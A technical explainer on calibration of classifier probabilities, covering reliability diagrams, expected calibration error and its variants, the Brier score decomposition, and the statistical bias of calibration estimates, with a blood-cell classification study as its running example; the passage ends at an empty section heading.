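# Calibration error in classifier probabilities, and how those probabilities affect human judgment

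## What does it mean for a stated probability to be calibrated?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and ordinary mail. Many classifiers attach a probability to each answer. Calibration is the match between these probabilities and how often the events happen. If it rains on about 80% of the days for which a forecaster gave an 80% chance of rain, the forecaster is calibrated at that level. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to meteorology, decades before machine learning became a field, and reprints a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck compared rain forecasts with the rain that fell. Psychologists have long tested the calibration of human judgment too. Both lines of research apply when a person reads a classifier's probability before making a judgment, because the probability expresses the classifier's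 confidence and may also change the person's.

### From an image to a decision

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, a preprint by Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), used 300 images of white blood cells, each either a blast or a non-blast. Blasts are immature cells, and an abnormal concentration of them is evidence of cancer. Three specialists in blood disease had agreed on the type of every cell, so each image had a known answer. A convolutional neural network, a program that learns visual patterns from example images, turned each image into a single number, which some participants saw as, for example, "86% probability of being a Blast".

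Neural networks do not usually produce a percentage directly. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe the usual route for two classes. The network first computes an unbounded number z, called a logit, and the sigmoid function then squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 1.8 converts to a probability of 86%. With two classes, one logit is enough, because the probability of non-blast is 1 minus the probability of blast. With more than two, the network computes a logit for each class, and the softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

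The inverse of the sigmoid converts a probability p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). On this scale 50% is 0, 90% is about 2.2 and 99% is about 4.6. Probabilities below 50% mirror those above it, so 10% is about −2.2. Log-odds stretch both ends of the probability scale. The step from 90% to 99% is slightly larger in log-odds than the step from 50% to 90%, even though it covers only 9 percentage points rather than 40.

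The sigmoid guarantees a number between 0 and 1. Nothing in it guarantees that 86% of the cells with an output of 86% are blasts, and that matters as soon as somebody acts on the number. The simplest decision rule names the class "blast" above 50% and "non-blast" below. But errors seldom cost the same in both directions, and Hegeman and colleagues derive the general rule in their supplement. Let t be a number between 0 and 1. Intervening on a blast gains 1 − t, intervening on a non-blast loses t, and doing nothing gains and loses nothing. With a probability p of blast, the expected gain from intervening is

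p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t

so it pays to intervene whenever p exceeds t. The cutoff t is the cost of a false alarm as a share of the combined cost of one false alarm and one miss. In an example from Silva Filho and colleagues, false alarms cost four times as much as misses and the cutoff is 0.8. If a missed cancer costs four times as much as a false alarm, the cutoff falls to 0.2.

This derivation assumes that p is the real frequency of blasts. Suppose a network outputs 30% for a group of cells of which only 10% are blasts. A doctor who correctly uses a cutoff of 0.2 intervenes on all of them, expecting to gain 0.1 per cell, but loses 0.1 per cell because the network's probability is too high.

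### The definition

Write X for the image, Y for the true type of the cell and f(X) for the probability of blast that the classifier outputs. The classifier is calibrated if, for every value p that it outputs,

P(Y = blast | f(X) = p) = p

A classifier is calibrated if, among all the cells it gives a probability p of being a blast, the share that are blasts is p. This has to hold separately at 10%, at 60% and at every other value it uses. A classifier whose outputs are too high for some cells and too low for others can have the right average over all cells and still be miscalibrated.

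The definition of calibration applies to groups of cases, and a single case can almost never satisfy it. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the example of a case with an output of 0.7, which is off by 0.3 if the event happens and by 0.7 if it does not. Only an output of 0 or 1 can match a single outcome exactly. But if ten cases have an output of 0.7 and seven of them turn out positive, the output exactly matches the share of positive cases. Silva Filho and colleagues quote the same explanation from the UK Met Office, which used to tell the public that a dry day after an 80% forecast of rain does not make the forecast wrong, because 80% does not mean that rain is certain.

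Whether a classifier is calibrated therefore depends on the population of cases it is used on. Half of the cells in the experiment were blasts. Suppose a network is calibrated on that mixture, and a laboratory then uses it where one cell in ten is a blast, while the cells of each type look the same as before. The odds of blast for every image are now one-ninth of what they were, which subtracts about 2.2 from the log-odds. Of the cells to which the unchanged network assigns an 80% probability of blast, only about 31% will be blasts.

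The probability of a named class is different from confidence. The blast probability can lie anywhere from 0% to 100%. Confidence is the probability of whichever class the classifier predicts, so with two classes it is the larger of the two probabilities and never falls below 50%. A blast probability of 14% is a confidence of 86% in "non-blast". Much of the machine-learning literature defines calibration in terms of confidence. For example, Guo and colleagues require that 80 out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 80% be correct.

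Even with only two classes, a classifier can meet the confidence definition without meeting the definition for the named class, although Silva Filho and colleagues call the two equivalent in that case. For example, a classifier might give 100 cells a blast probability of 80%, of which 70 are blasts, and another 100 cells a blast probability of 20%, of which 10 are blasts. Its confidence in the predicted class is 80% for all 200 cells, and it classifies 70 cells correctly in the first group and 90 in the second, which is 80% overall. Its confidence is therefore perfectly calibrated, but its blast probabilities are ten points too high in both groups. Lane explains that errors for different classes can cancel when only the predicted class counts. A classifier with calibrated blast probabilities also has calibrated confidence, so the definition for the named class is the stricter one. Hegeman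 and colleagues apply this stricter definition to their cells.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of cases classified correctly after a cutoff converts the probabilities into classes. With a 50% cutoff, the network in the blood-cell experiment was about 94% accurate. Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate blasts from non-blasts, regardless of where they lie on the scale. Medical researchers often measure it with the C-statistic, which *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* defines as the share of all possible pairs of one positive and one negative case in which the positive case has the higher probability. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

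Calibration does not imply either property, and neither property implies calibration. Two imaginary classifiers illustrate this. Each classifies 100 cells, 50 of which are blasts.

The first classifier outputs 50% for every cell. Half of the cells are blasts, so it is perfectly calibrated. But it ranks no cell above any other, so a doctor who classified cells using only its output would do no better than chance.

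The second classifier outputs 55% for every blast and 45% for every non-blast. With a cutoff at 50% it makes no mistakes, and its C-statistic is 1. But all of the cells at 55% are blasts and none of the cells at 45% are, so each probability is off by 45 points. This error does no harm at a 50% cutoff, but it can at others. If doctors take the probabilities at face value, one who intervenes above 20% would intervene on every cell, and one who waits for 80% would never intervene. Neither would benefit from the classifier's perfect separation of blasts from non-blasts.

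Only the second classifier can be repaired. Anyone who has checked its outputs against the true cell types can replace 55% with 100% and 45% with 0%, which makes the classifier perfect. Transforming a trained model's probabilities to match observed frequencies is called recalibration. No transformation helps the first classifier, because it gives the same number every time and would still do so afterward. Hegeman and colleagues similarly distinguish what a participant has picked up from the images from how the participant uses the probability scale. If a participant answers 80% for a set of images of which 60% show blasts, that answer means 60% for the purpose of any decision.

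A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still be uninformative. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, imagines ten images, seven of cats, two of dogs and one of a toad, and a model that always answers "cat" with a probability of 70%. The model is perfectly calibrated because it is right 70% of the time, but it never identifies a dog or a toad. A model can also rank cases well but give inaccurate probabilities, which is a familiar worry in medicine. *Calibration: the Achilles heel of predictive analytics* describes risk estimates that are too high for all patients. Such estimates can still rank the patients correctly. The paper also cites systematic reviews that found researchers assess calibration far less often than discrimination.

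### How to read a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against stated probability. Each point represents a bin of cases with similar stated probabilities, and there are often ten bins of equal width. The point's horizontal position is the average stated probability in the bin, and its vertical position is the share of those cases in which the event happened. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. A point above the diagonal means the event happened more often than stated, and a point below it means less often. The classifier that always outputs 50% yields a single point, in the middle of the diagonal. The one that outputs 45% and 55% yields two points, one near the middle of the bottom edge and the other near the middle of the top edge.

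Hallenbeck's 1920 table holds 123 rain forecasts. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, a frequency of 53%, so their point on the diagram lies above the diagonal. Rain followed 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20% and 29%, or 23%, so their point lies a little below it. Across the whole diagram, Silva Filho and colleagues find that the higher forecasts were about ten points too low. They also advise reading the diagram horizontally. A forecaster controls the stated probability and not the weather, so a point above the diagonal is best seen as too far left, and the forecaster can correct it by stating a higher probability.

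A gap means less when the bin contains few cases. The standard error of a frequency of 8 in 15 is about 13 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily have produced that point by chance. Hallenbeck's two highest bins contain one forecast each. It rained both times, so both points sit at 100%, but a single dry day would have put either of them at zero. Guo and colleagues point out that the plain diagram does not show the proportion of cases in each bin. A histogram of the stated probabilities above or below the plot can show this, and Lane adds error bars to the points. Lane also prefers to place each point at the average stated probability in its bin rather than at the bin's centre, which can mislead when the cases cluster towards one side.

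The axis labels also need checking. A diagram for a named class runs from 0% to 100%. A diagram for confidence has accuracy on its vertical axis and, with two classes, no points to the left of 50%. It would therefore not show the errors that cancelled in the count of 200 cells. Both kinds show the whole pattern of error, but single-number summaries lose that detail. These include expected calibration error, which averages the gaps, and the Brier score, which also reflects discrimination.

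### The same test for people

The definition of calibration applies to a probability however it was produced. Hegeman and colleagues state it in the same terms for a human judge. Over all the occasions on which the judge gives a probability p, the event should occur with frequency p. Their participants looked at the same images that the network had processed and typed a number from 0% to 100% in answer to "What is the probability the cell is a Blast?" The researchers could then sort the answers into bins, check them against the true cell types, and compare the participants' calibration with the network's.

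Measuring calibration from human answers takes some extra care. Each participant judged 100 cells in the first phase of the experiment, and the researchers sorted each person's answers into five bins, which leaves few answers per bin. People also like round numbers, so many answers are multiples of 5% or 10%, and some of those lie on the border between two bins. The researchers computed their measures with the border cases assigned each way and averaged the results.

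A person and a machine can both be calibrated and still report different levels of confidence on the same scale. If confidence is calibrated, the share of correct decisions at each level of confidence equals that level, so average confidence equals overall accuracy. A network with an accuracy of 94% is therefore calibrated only if its average confidence is 94%. The novices in the experiment classified about 70% of the cells correctly before they saw any of the network's output, so calibration would have required an average confidence of about 70%. The network and a novice could report 97% and 65% confidence for the same cell and both be calibrated. A novice who adopted the network's average confidence without becoming more accurate would be overconfident by about 24 percentage points.

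## How is expected calibration error computed?

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across the bins of a reliability diagram, weighting each bin by the number of cases it contains. An ECE of 0 means there is no gap in any bin, and an ECE of 0.15 means the gap averages 15 percentage points.

The calculation has five steps:

1. Sort the cases into bins by their stated probability, for example 0 to 20%, 20 to 40% and so on.
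2. In each bin, average the stated probabilities and find the share of cases in which the event happened.
3. Subtract one from the other and ignore the sign.
4. Multiply this gap by the bin's share of all cases.
5. Add up the results.

In symbols,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |o_b − p_b|

where the sum runs over the bins, n_b is the number of cases in bin b, N is the total number of cases, p_b is the average stated probability in the bin and o_b is the observed frequency.

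Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced ECE, with ten bins, in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) to evaluate recalibration methods. They used it again in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), which later work usually cites as the origin. Guo and colleagues (2017) then made ECE the main measure in their study of neural networks. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019), Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues called it the most popular measure of calibration and set out to show its flaws.

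The word "expected" refers to an ideal quantity that nobody can observe. It is the average distance between the probability the classifier outputs and the true frequency of the event among cases with exactly that probability, taken over all the cases the classifier could be applied to. In a finite sample, hardly any two cases have exactly the same probability, so the calculation groups cases with similar probabilities into bins. The accuracy of this approximation depends on the number of cases and the choice of bins.

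### A worked example

Suppose a network assigns a probability of blast to 100 cells, and a researcher sorts them into five bins of equal width.

| Mean stated probability | Cells | Blasts | Observed frequency | Gap | Gap × share of cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.30 | 25 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.055 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.70 | 25 | 23 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.055 |
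| 0.90 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.020 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.15. The unweighted average of the five gaps is 0.128. The ECE is higher because the two bins with the largest gaps hold half of the cells, and the bin with no gap holds only ten.

### Versions of the measure

The table compares the predicted probability of one class, blast, with the share of cases that are blasts. Naeini and colleagues defined ECE this way for two-class classifiers. Guo and colleagues work with many classes, so they bin cases by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. This version is often called top-label ECE.

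The two versions of ECE agree for the 100 cells. Forty cells have a confidence of 0.90 and the network classifies all of them correctly, 50 have a confidence of 0.70 and it gets 46 right, and the remaining ten have a confidence of 0.50 and it gets half right. The weighted gaps again add up to 0.15. The two versions agree here because the example is symmetric. In the earlier case of 200 cells, where the blast probabilities were ten points too high in both groups but confidence matched accuracy overall, ECE for the named class is 0.10 and top-label ECE is 0. An ECE for a two-class model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

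Pavlovic works through the top-label version for nine images, each of a cat, a dog or a toad. With five bins, the highest probabilities fall into three of them:

- Two images have an average confidence of 0.545, and the model gets one right.
- Four have an average of about 0.69, and it gets three right.
- Three have an average of about 0.87, and it gets two right.

The gaps are about 0.05, 0.06 and 0.20, and the ECE is 0.104. Of the 27 probabilities the model produced, the calculation uses nine.

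Top-label ECE does not use the remaining 18, and these can matter. Pavlovic borrows an example in which a self-driving car has to decide whether an image shows a person, an animal or no creature. Suppose, for illustration, that the model assigns 70% to "no creature", 25% to "animal" and 5% to "person" in each of 100 images, and that 70 of the images are empty, five show animals and 25 show people. Top-label ECE is 0, because the model predicts "no creature" with a confidence of 70% and is right 70% of the time. But people appear in 25% of the images, five times the probability the model assigned. A car that brakes when the probability of a person exceeds 10% would not brake for any of these images.

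The remedy is to treat each class in turn as the named class, calculate ECE for it and average over the classes. In the driving example, the three errors are 0, 0.20 and 0.20, which average about 0.13. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) call this classwise-ECE in *Beyond temperature scaling*. Nixon and colleagues proposed the same formula under the name "static calibration error", along with an "adaptive" version whose bins contain equal numbers of predictions. Researchers still use both versions, for example in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026).

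Kull and colleagues define a classifier as fully calibrated if, among all cases that receive the same list of probabilities, each class occurs in the proportion listed for it. Class-by-class calibration is weaker because it only requires each probability to be right when taken alone, and confidence calibration only requires the highest one to be right. Researchers mostly measure these weaker properties because few cases share a whole list.

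Real networks show the same discrepancy as the driving example. Kull and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and recalibrated it by temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number. They then tested whether the remaining error was larger than chance would produce. They drew 10,000 sets of simulated labels from the network's own probabilities, which made the network calibrated for those labels, and counted how often the ECE on the simulated labels exceeded the ECE on the real ones. This happened 170 times, giving a p-value of 0.017. They could not reject confidence calibration at their strict 1% threshold, although they would have at the more common 5%. They did reject class-by-class calibration, with a p-value below 0.0001. The errors for class 2 and class 4 ran in opposite directions, and temperature scaling cannot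 correct both because it rescales all the logits by the same number.

The choice of ECE version can also change which recalibration method looks best. Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. This method replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin on separate data. It reduced top-label ECE from 0.067 to 0.015 (78%), but reduced an otherwise identical measure that separates the classes only from 0.224 to 0.181 (19%). Applying histogram binning to each class separately lowered the class-by-class error further, to 0.156, but raised top-label ECE to 0.083, which is worse than with no recalibration. The levels of the class-by-class figures deserve some caution because ImageNet has a thousand classes, so few images can fall into any one bin.

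When there are many classes, most of the probabilities are close to zero, and so are their gaps, which pull the average down however poorly calibrated the larger probabilities are. A class-by-class error of 0.02 is therefore not comparable with a top-label error of 0.02, or with a class-by-class error from a task with a different number of classes. Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01 or 0.001. Measures with the same name may also be computed differently. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) points out that the widely used code for static calibration error pools the classes before comparing probabilities with frequencies, whereas Nixon and colleagues' definition keeps them separate.

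Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any of the same bins, which is 0.22 for the 100 cells. Naeini and colleagues introduced it together with ECE, and Guo and colleagues recommend it for high-risk uses, where the worst error matters more than the average one. In one of Naeini and colleagues' simulations, a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, was 99% accurate and had a C-statistic of 1. Its ECE was 0.14 and its MCE was 0.35, so its probabilities were off by 35 percentage points in its worst bin. MCE doesn't weight bins by their number of cases, so a bin with only two or three cases can determine the result by chance.

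### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, does not use bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

Suppose every cell in the table has its bin's mean probability. The 20 cells at 0.10 are all non-blasts, and each has a squared error of 0.01. At 0.30 there are two blasts, with squared errors of 0.49 each, and 23 non-blasts, with squared errors of 0.09 each. The squared errors of all 100 cells add up to 9.0, so their mean, the Brier score, is 0.09.

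In 1973 Murphy, also a meteorologist, showed that this score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency, with the same weights as in ECE. Despite its name, lower is better. For the 100 cells it is

0.20 × 0.10² + 0.25 × 0.22² + 0 + 0.25 × 0.22² + 0.20 × 0.10² = 0.0282

Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's observed frequency and the overall frequency of the event, here 0.50. It is high when the classifier separates cases with different outcomes into different bins:

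0.20 × 0.50² + 0.25 × 0.42² + 0 + 0.25 × 0.42² + 0.20 × 0.50² = 0.1882

Uncertainty depends only on the event's overall frequency, o. It equals o(1 − o), which is 0.25 when half of the cells are blasts and smaller when either type is rare. The three parts give 0.0282 − 0.1882 + 0.25 = 0.09, as before.

In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert derives the parts by comparing three sets of forecasts. The original forecasts for the 100 cells score 0.09. Recalibrating them, by replacing each stated probability with the frequency observed in its bin (0.30 becomes 0.08 and 0.70 becomes 0.92), improves the score to 0.0618. Forecasting the overall frequency of 0.50 for every cell scores 0.25. Reliability is the improvement from recalibration, 0.09 − 0.0618 = 0.0282. Resolution is the advantage of the recalibrated forecasts over the constant one, 0.25 − 0.0618 =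 0.1882.

This is also why reliability and resolution need different remedies. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. Recalibration therefore could not help the classifier that always outputs 50%.

### Absolute and squared gaps

ECE and reliability use the same gaps, but reliability squares them, which gives large gaps more influence. In the worked example, the two bins with gaps of 0.22 account for 73% of the ECE and 86% of the reliability. The two measures can rank models differently when the models' errors are spread differently. Suppose one model is off by 10 points in every bin, and another is perfectly calibrated for 80% of cases and off by 40 points for the rest. The second model looks better on ECE (0.08 versus 0.10), but the first looks better on reliability (0.01 versus 0.032).

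The decision rule from the previous section gives a reason to prefer squares. A doctor who intervenes above a cutoff t gains q − t per case, where q is the true frequency. If the stated probability p is higher than q, the doctor errs only when the cutoff lies between them, and the error then costs t − q. Averaged over all cutoffs from 0 to 1, with each equally likely, the cost is

(p − q)² / 2

The result is the same when p is too low. More cutoffs fall within a 40-point gap than within a 10-point gap, and the loss is larger at most of them, so the average loss is 16 times as large. This doesn't hold for a single known cutoff, where a large gap can be harmless and a small one harmful.

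Nixon and colleagues also recommend squared gaps, based on experiments, but their evidence is mixed. They ranked ten models on each of several datasets using many variants of calibration error and measured how well the rankings agreed, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On CIFAR-10, the rankings from variants with squared gaps agreed more, averaging 0.60 against 0.43 for absolute gaps. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they agreed less, averaging 0.19 against 0.35. None of these values is high, so which model is best calibrated will often depend on which of two reasonable measures is used.

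### What a low or high ECE leaves out

ECE takes no account of discrimination. The table below compares the two imaginary classifiers from the previous section with the worked example and a reversed version of it. Half of the cells are blasts in every case. The reversed version swaps the worked example's stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so its stated probabilities are 0, 0.08, 0.50, 0.92 and 1, and its observed frequencies are 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90.

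| Classifier | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states 50% | 0.00 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.2500 |
| Worked example | 0.15 | 0.0282 | 0.1882 | 0.0900 |
| Reversed example | 0.15 | 0.0282 | 0.0840 | 0.1942 |
| 55% for every blast, 45% for every non-blast | 0.45 | 0.2025 | 0.2500 | 0.2025 |

The classifier that does not use the image has the best ECE, and the one that separates the two types perfectly has the worst. Kull and colleagues consider this a basic limitation of every measure based on the reliability diagram.

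ECE also doesn't show the direction of the error. The worked example and its reverse both score 0.15, although the probabilities are too close to 50% in the first and too far from it in the second. Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025), in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, discuss a signed version that keeps the plus or minus of each gap, and they warn that gaps in different bins can cancel. In the worked example, the blast probabilities are too high in the two lowest bins and too low by the same amounts in the two highest, so the signed error is 0. When computed from confidence instead, the signed error is 0.15, because accuracy is 91% and average confidence is only 76%. A signed error of 0 for a named class can therefore hide a consistent lack of confidence.

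ECE also misses errors that cancel inside a bin. The middle bin of the worked example has ten cells, an average probability of 0.50 and five blasts, so its gap is 0. But it could consist of five blasts at 0.42 and five non-blasts at 0.58. The blast frequency would then be 100% at 0.42 and 0% at 0.58, an error of 58 percentage points in both cases. Splitting the bin at 0.50 would raise the ECE from 0.15 to 0.208. Nixon and colleagues warn that a fall in ECE may therefore reflect more cancellation rather than better calibration.

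The Brier score does change, rising from 0.09 to 0.0986, because it treats each cell separately. But its three parts still add up to 0.09 when calculated from the bin averages. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) shows that Murphy's equation is exact only if all the forecasts in a bin are equal. Otherwise it needs two more terms, one for how much the forecasts vary within each bin and one for whether events are more frequent when the forecasts in a bin are higher. For 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature in the Pacific, Stephenson and colleagues found that the three-part sum exceeded the true Brier score of 0.19 by up to 25% when they used only a few bins.

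### Why report a proper scoring rule as well

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability he or she believes. The Brier score has this property. If an event has a true probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot affect the second term on the right, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Averaging the absolute differences between forecast and outcome would instead reward exaggeration. For an event with a true probability of 70%, an honest forecast of 70% has an expected difference of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% has one of 0.30.

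Log-loss, another proper scoring rule, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. It penalizes confident errors far more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier score for that case is 0.98 and the log-loss is 4.6. If the forecast was 0.01%, the Brier score rises only slightly, to almost 1, but the log-loss doubles to 9.2. Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that proper scores in general split into reliability and resolution terms, as the Brier score does. A forecaster therefore cannot get a good proper score by being calibrated but uninformative, which is why Kull and colleagues want such a score reported alongside ECE.

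A proper score cannot replace ECE because it mixes calibration with discrimination. In the table of four classifiers, the reversed classifier and the one that outputs 45% or 55% have similar Brier scores, 0.194 and 0.203. Recalibration would lower the second score to 0 but the first only to 0.166, because most of the first score comes from blasts and non-blasts that are assigned the same probability.

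## How far can a measured calibration error be trusted?

A perfectly calibrated classifier almost never gets an ECE of 0. Suppose it gives ten cells a blast probability of 70%, and such cells are blasts 70% of the time. The chance that exactly seven of the ten are blasts is 27%, and any other count leaves a gap of at least 10 percentage points. ECE adds the absolute values of the gaps, so a bin with one blast too few doesn't cancel out a bin with one too many, and chance deviations accumulate.

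### The ECE that chance alone produces

In a bin of n cases with a true frequency q, the observed frequency varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n). If it roughly follows a normal distribution, its average distance from q is

√(2/π) × √(q(1 − q)/n) ≈ 0.8 × √(q(1 − q)/n)

A perfectly calibrated classifier has an expected gap between predicted probability and observed frequency of about 0.075 in a bin of 24 cases and about 0.012 in a bin of 1,000, if the true frequency is 0.7. Halving the expected gap takes four times as many cases. Chance has less effect near the ends of the scale. With 20 cases, the expected gap is about 0.09 at a true frequency of 0.5 and about 0.05 at 0.9.

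Using more bins leaves fewer cases in each, which raises the total. If N perfectly calibrated probabilities are spread evenly over K bins of equal width, the expected ECE is roughly 0.32 × √(K/N):

| Cases | 5 bins | 10 bins | 15 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.039 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.012 |

The 100 cells in the previous section's worked example had an ECE of 0.15. A perfectly calibrated network with the same stated probabilities would have an average ECE of about 0.07, with a standard deviation of about 0.025 across samples, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the 0.15. But subtracting 0.07 from 0.15 would overcorrect, because when the true gap in a bin is large, chance is about as likely to narrow the measured gap as to widen it, and the two effects nearly cancel. The upward bias is greatest when the true error is close to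 zero, so it matters most for the best-calibrated models.

### Scoring people on 100 judgments

Studies of human calibration often score each participant on about 100 judgments. With five bins and evenly spread answers, a perfectly calibrated person would get an ECE of about 0.07. Two such people could easily score 0.05 and 0.09 by chance alone.

Averaging over many participants reduces the noise in ECE but not the bias. If 100 perfectly calibrated people each made 100 judgments, their average ECE would still be about 0.07, with a standard error of only 0.0025. A reader could mistake that for precise evidence of miscalibration. Pooling all 10,000 judgments before computing the ECE would lower the ECE expected by chance to 0.007, but it would also let one person's overconfidence offset another's underconfidence.

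Comparing ECE between groups is safer than interpreting its absolute level, provided that everyone makes the same number of judgments. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, participants made 100 scored judgments before seeing the network's output and 120 afterward. The increase alone would lower a calibrated person's expected ECE by about 0.006, but it applies to every group, so it largely cancels out when the groups' changes are compared.

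### Miscalibration that wide bins hide

Fewer, wider bins reduce the chance error, but they let real errors within a bin cancel. The previous section showed this for ten cells in one bin, and it can happen across the whole scale. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, construct a classifier whose every probability is wrong by 20 percentage points. Its errors alternate between too high and too low, completing 25 cycles across its range. The true average squared error is 0.04. Even with unlimited data, the binned version is at most 0.016 with ten bins and 0.008 with five. Real classifiers are unlikely to be this erratic, but a milder version of the problem affects any classifier whose errors change direction within a bin.

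Binning and finite samples bias the estimate in opposite directions. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, analyze the two effects separately for two-class classifiers. Averaging within bins gives a value no higher than the true calibration error, but estimating that value from a finite sample gives a higher result on average. The average measured ECE can therefore be above or below the true error.

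Futami and Fujisawa also prove how the combined error depends on the number of bins. For B bins of equal width and n test cases, the expected distance between the measured and true values is at most

(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2 / n)

where L limits how steeply the true frequency can change as the stated probability changes. More bins shrink the left-hand term, which comes from cancellation, and enlarge the right-hand term, which comes from chance. The sum is smallest when B grows in proportion to the cube root of n, so a test set eight times as large calls for only twice as many bins. The remaining error then shrinks with the cube root of n as well, and halving it takes eight times as many cases.

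This result shows how the number of bins should grow, but its bound is too loose to be useful for a small study. With 100 cases and L = 1, the value for a perfectly calibrated classifier, the bound is lowest at about ten bins, where it still allows an error of more than 0.5. Futami and Fujisawa add that binning cannot converge faster even when the true frequencies vary very smoothly, which is one reason to look for methods without bins.

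### Equal widths or equal numbers

Equal-width bins suit a reliability diagram because they cover the scale evenly, but they can divide the cases very unevenly. An accurate image classifier has a confidence close to 100% for most images, so nearly all of them fall in the top bin and each lower bin holds only a few. Equal-mass bins, which Nixon and colleagues use in their adaptive calibration error, each hold the same number of cases.

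Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, compared the two using simulations in which they knew the true calibration error. They started from the outputs of ten networks trained on three collections of photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet). For each network, they fitted one curve to the distribution of its confidence and another to the relation between confidence and accuracy, which together determine the true error exactly. They then drew 1,000 artificial test sets from these curves, estimated the calibration error on each, and calculated the bias as the difference between the average estimate and the true value. They measured calibration error as the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, rather than as the average absolute gap.

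Equal-mass bins had less bias than equal-width bins on all three collections, though the advantage was smaller on ImageNet, where confidence is less concentrated near 100%. Futami and Fujisawa's bounds do not predict this advantage, since their bound for equal-mass bins shrinks at the same rate as their bound for equal-width bins and is somewhat larger. But their bounds have to cover every possible distribution of probabilities, whereas Roelofs and colleagues tested distributions from real networks. Equal-mass bins are harder to use with human answers, because when many people answer exactly 50% or 80%, equalizing the counts may require putting identical answers in different bins.

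Roelofs and colleagues also proposed a way to choose the number of bins from the data. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more as long as the observed frequency never falls from one bin to the next. A fall suggests that the bins have become small enough for chance to reverse their order. They tested the estimators by using each to choose among three recalibration methods for the ten networks. Choosing by the usual ECE, with 15 equal-width bins, gave the method with the lowest true error for three networks, and choosing by the new estimator did so for seven.

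That comparison somewhat favours the new method, because all the curves the researchers fitted rise steadily and the simulated classifiers therefore satisfy the method's assumption. The researchers do give a theoretical reason to expect rising curves from networks trained in the usual way. But Chatterjee and Barber's alternating classifier breaks the assumption, and the method would probably stop at too few bins to detect the classifier's errors.

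Roelofs and colleagues also used the simulations to test how much data it takes to detect miscalibration. Allowing a 5% rate of false alarms, they found that detecting an error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, the error had to exceed 10 points to be detected reliably. A person scored on 100 judgments could therefore be substantially miscalibrated without a test detecting it.

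### Subtracting the chance error

A debiased estimator subtracts an estimate of how much chance has added to the measured error. For squared gaps, the correction in a bin of n cases with observed frequency o is o(1 − o)/(n − 1), the estimated variance of o. In the worked example, the corrections lower the reliability from 0.0282 to 0.0239.

The correction can overshoot. The middle bin of that example has no gap, so subtracting the correction gives it a value of −0.028. If most bins are like this, the total is also negative, which is impossible for a true calibration error. Lane notes that debiased versions for both squared and absolute gaps can give small negative values. The absolute version has no simple formula, so the bias is estimated by simulating frequencies around the observed ones and averaging the resulting ECEs. The amount by which this average exceeds the measured ECE is then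 subtracted from the measured ECE.

Which correction works better depends on the true calibration error, which is unknown. On realistic, miscalibrated networks, the method of Roelofs and colleagues had about 30% less average absolute bias than the debiased estimator with equal-mass bins, but it had more bias on perfectly calibrated networks. Both corrections were better than the usual ECE.

### Measuring without bins

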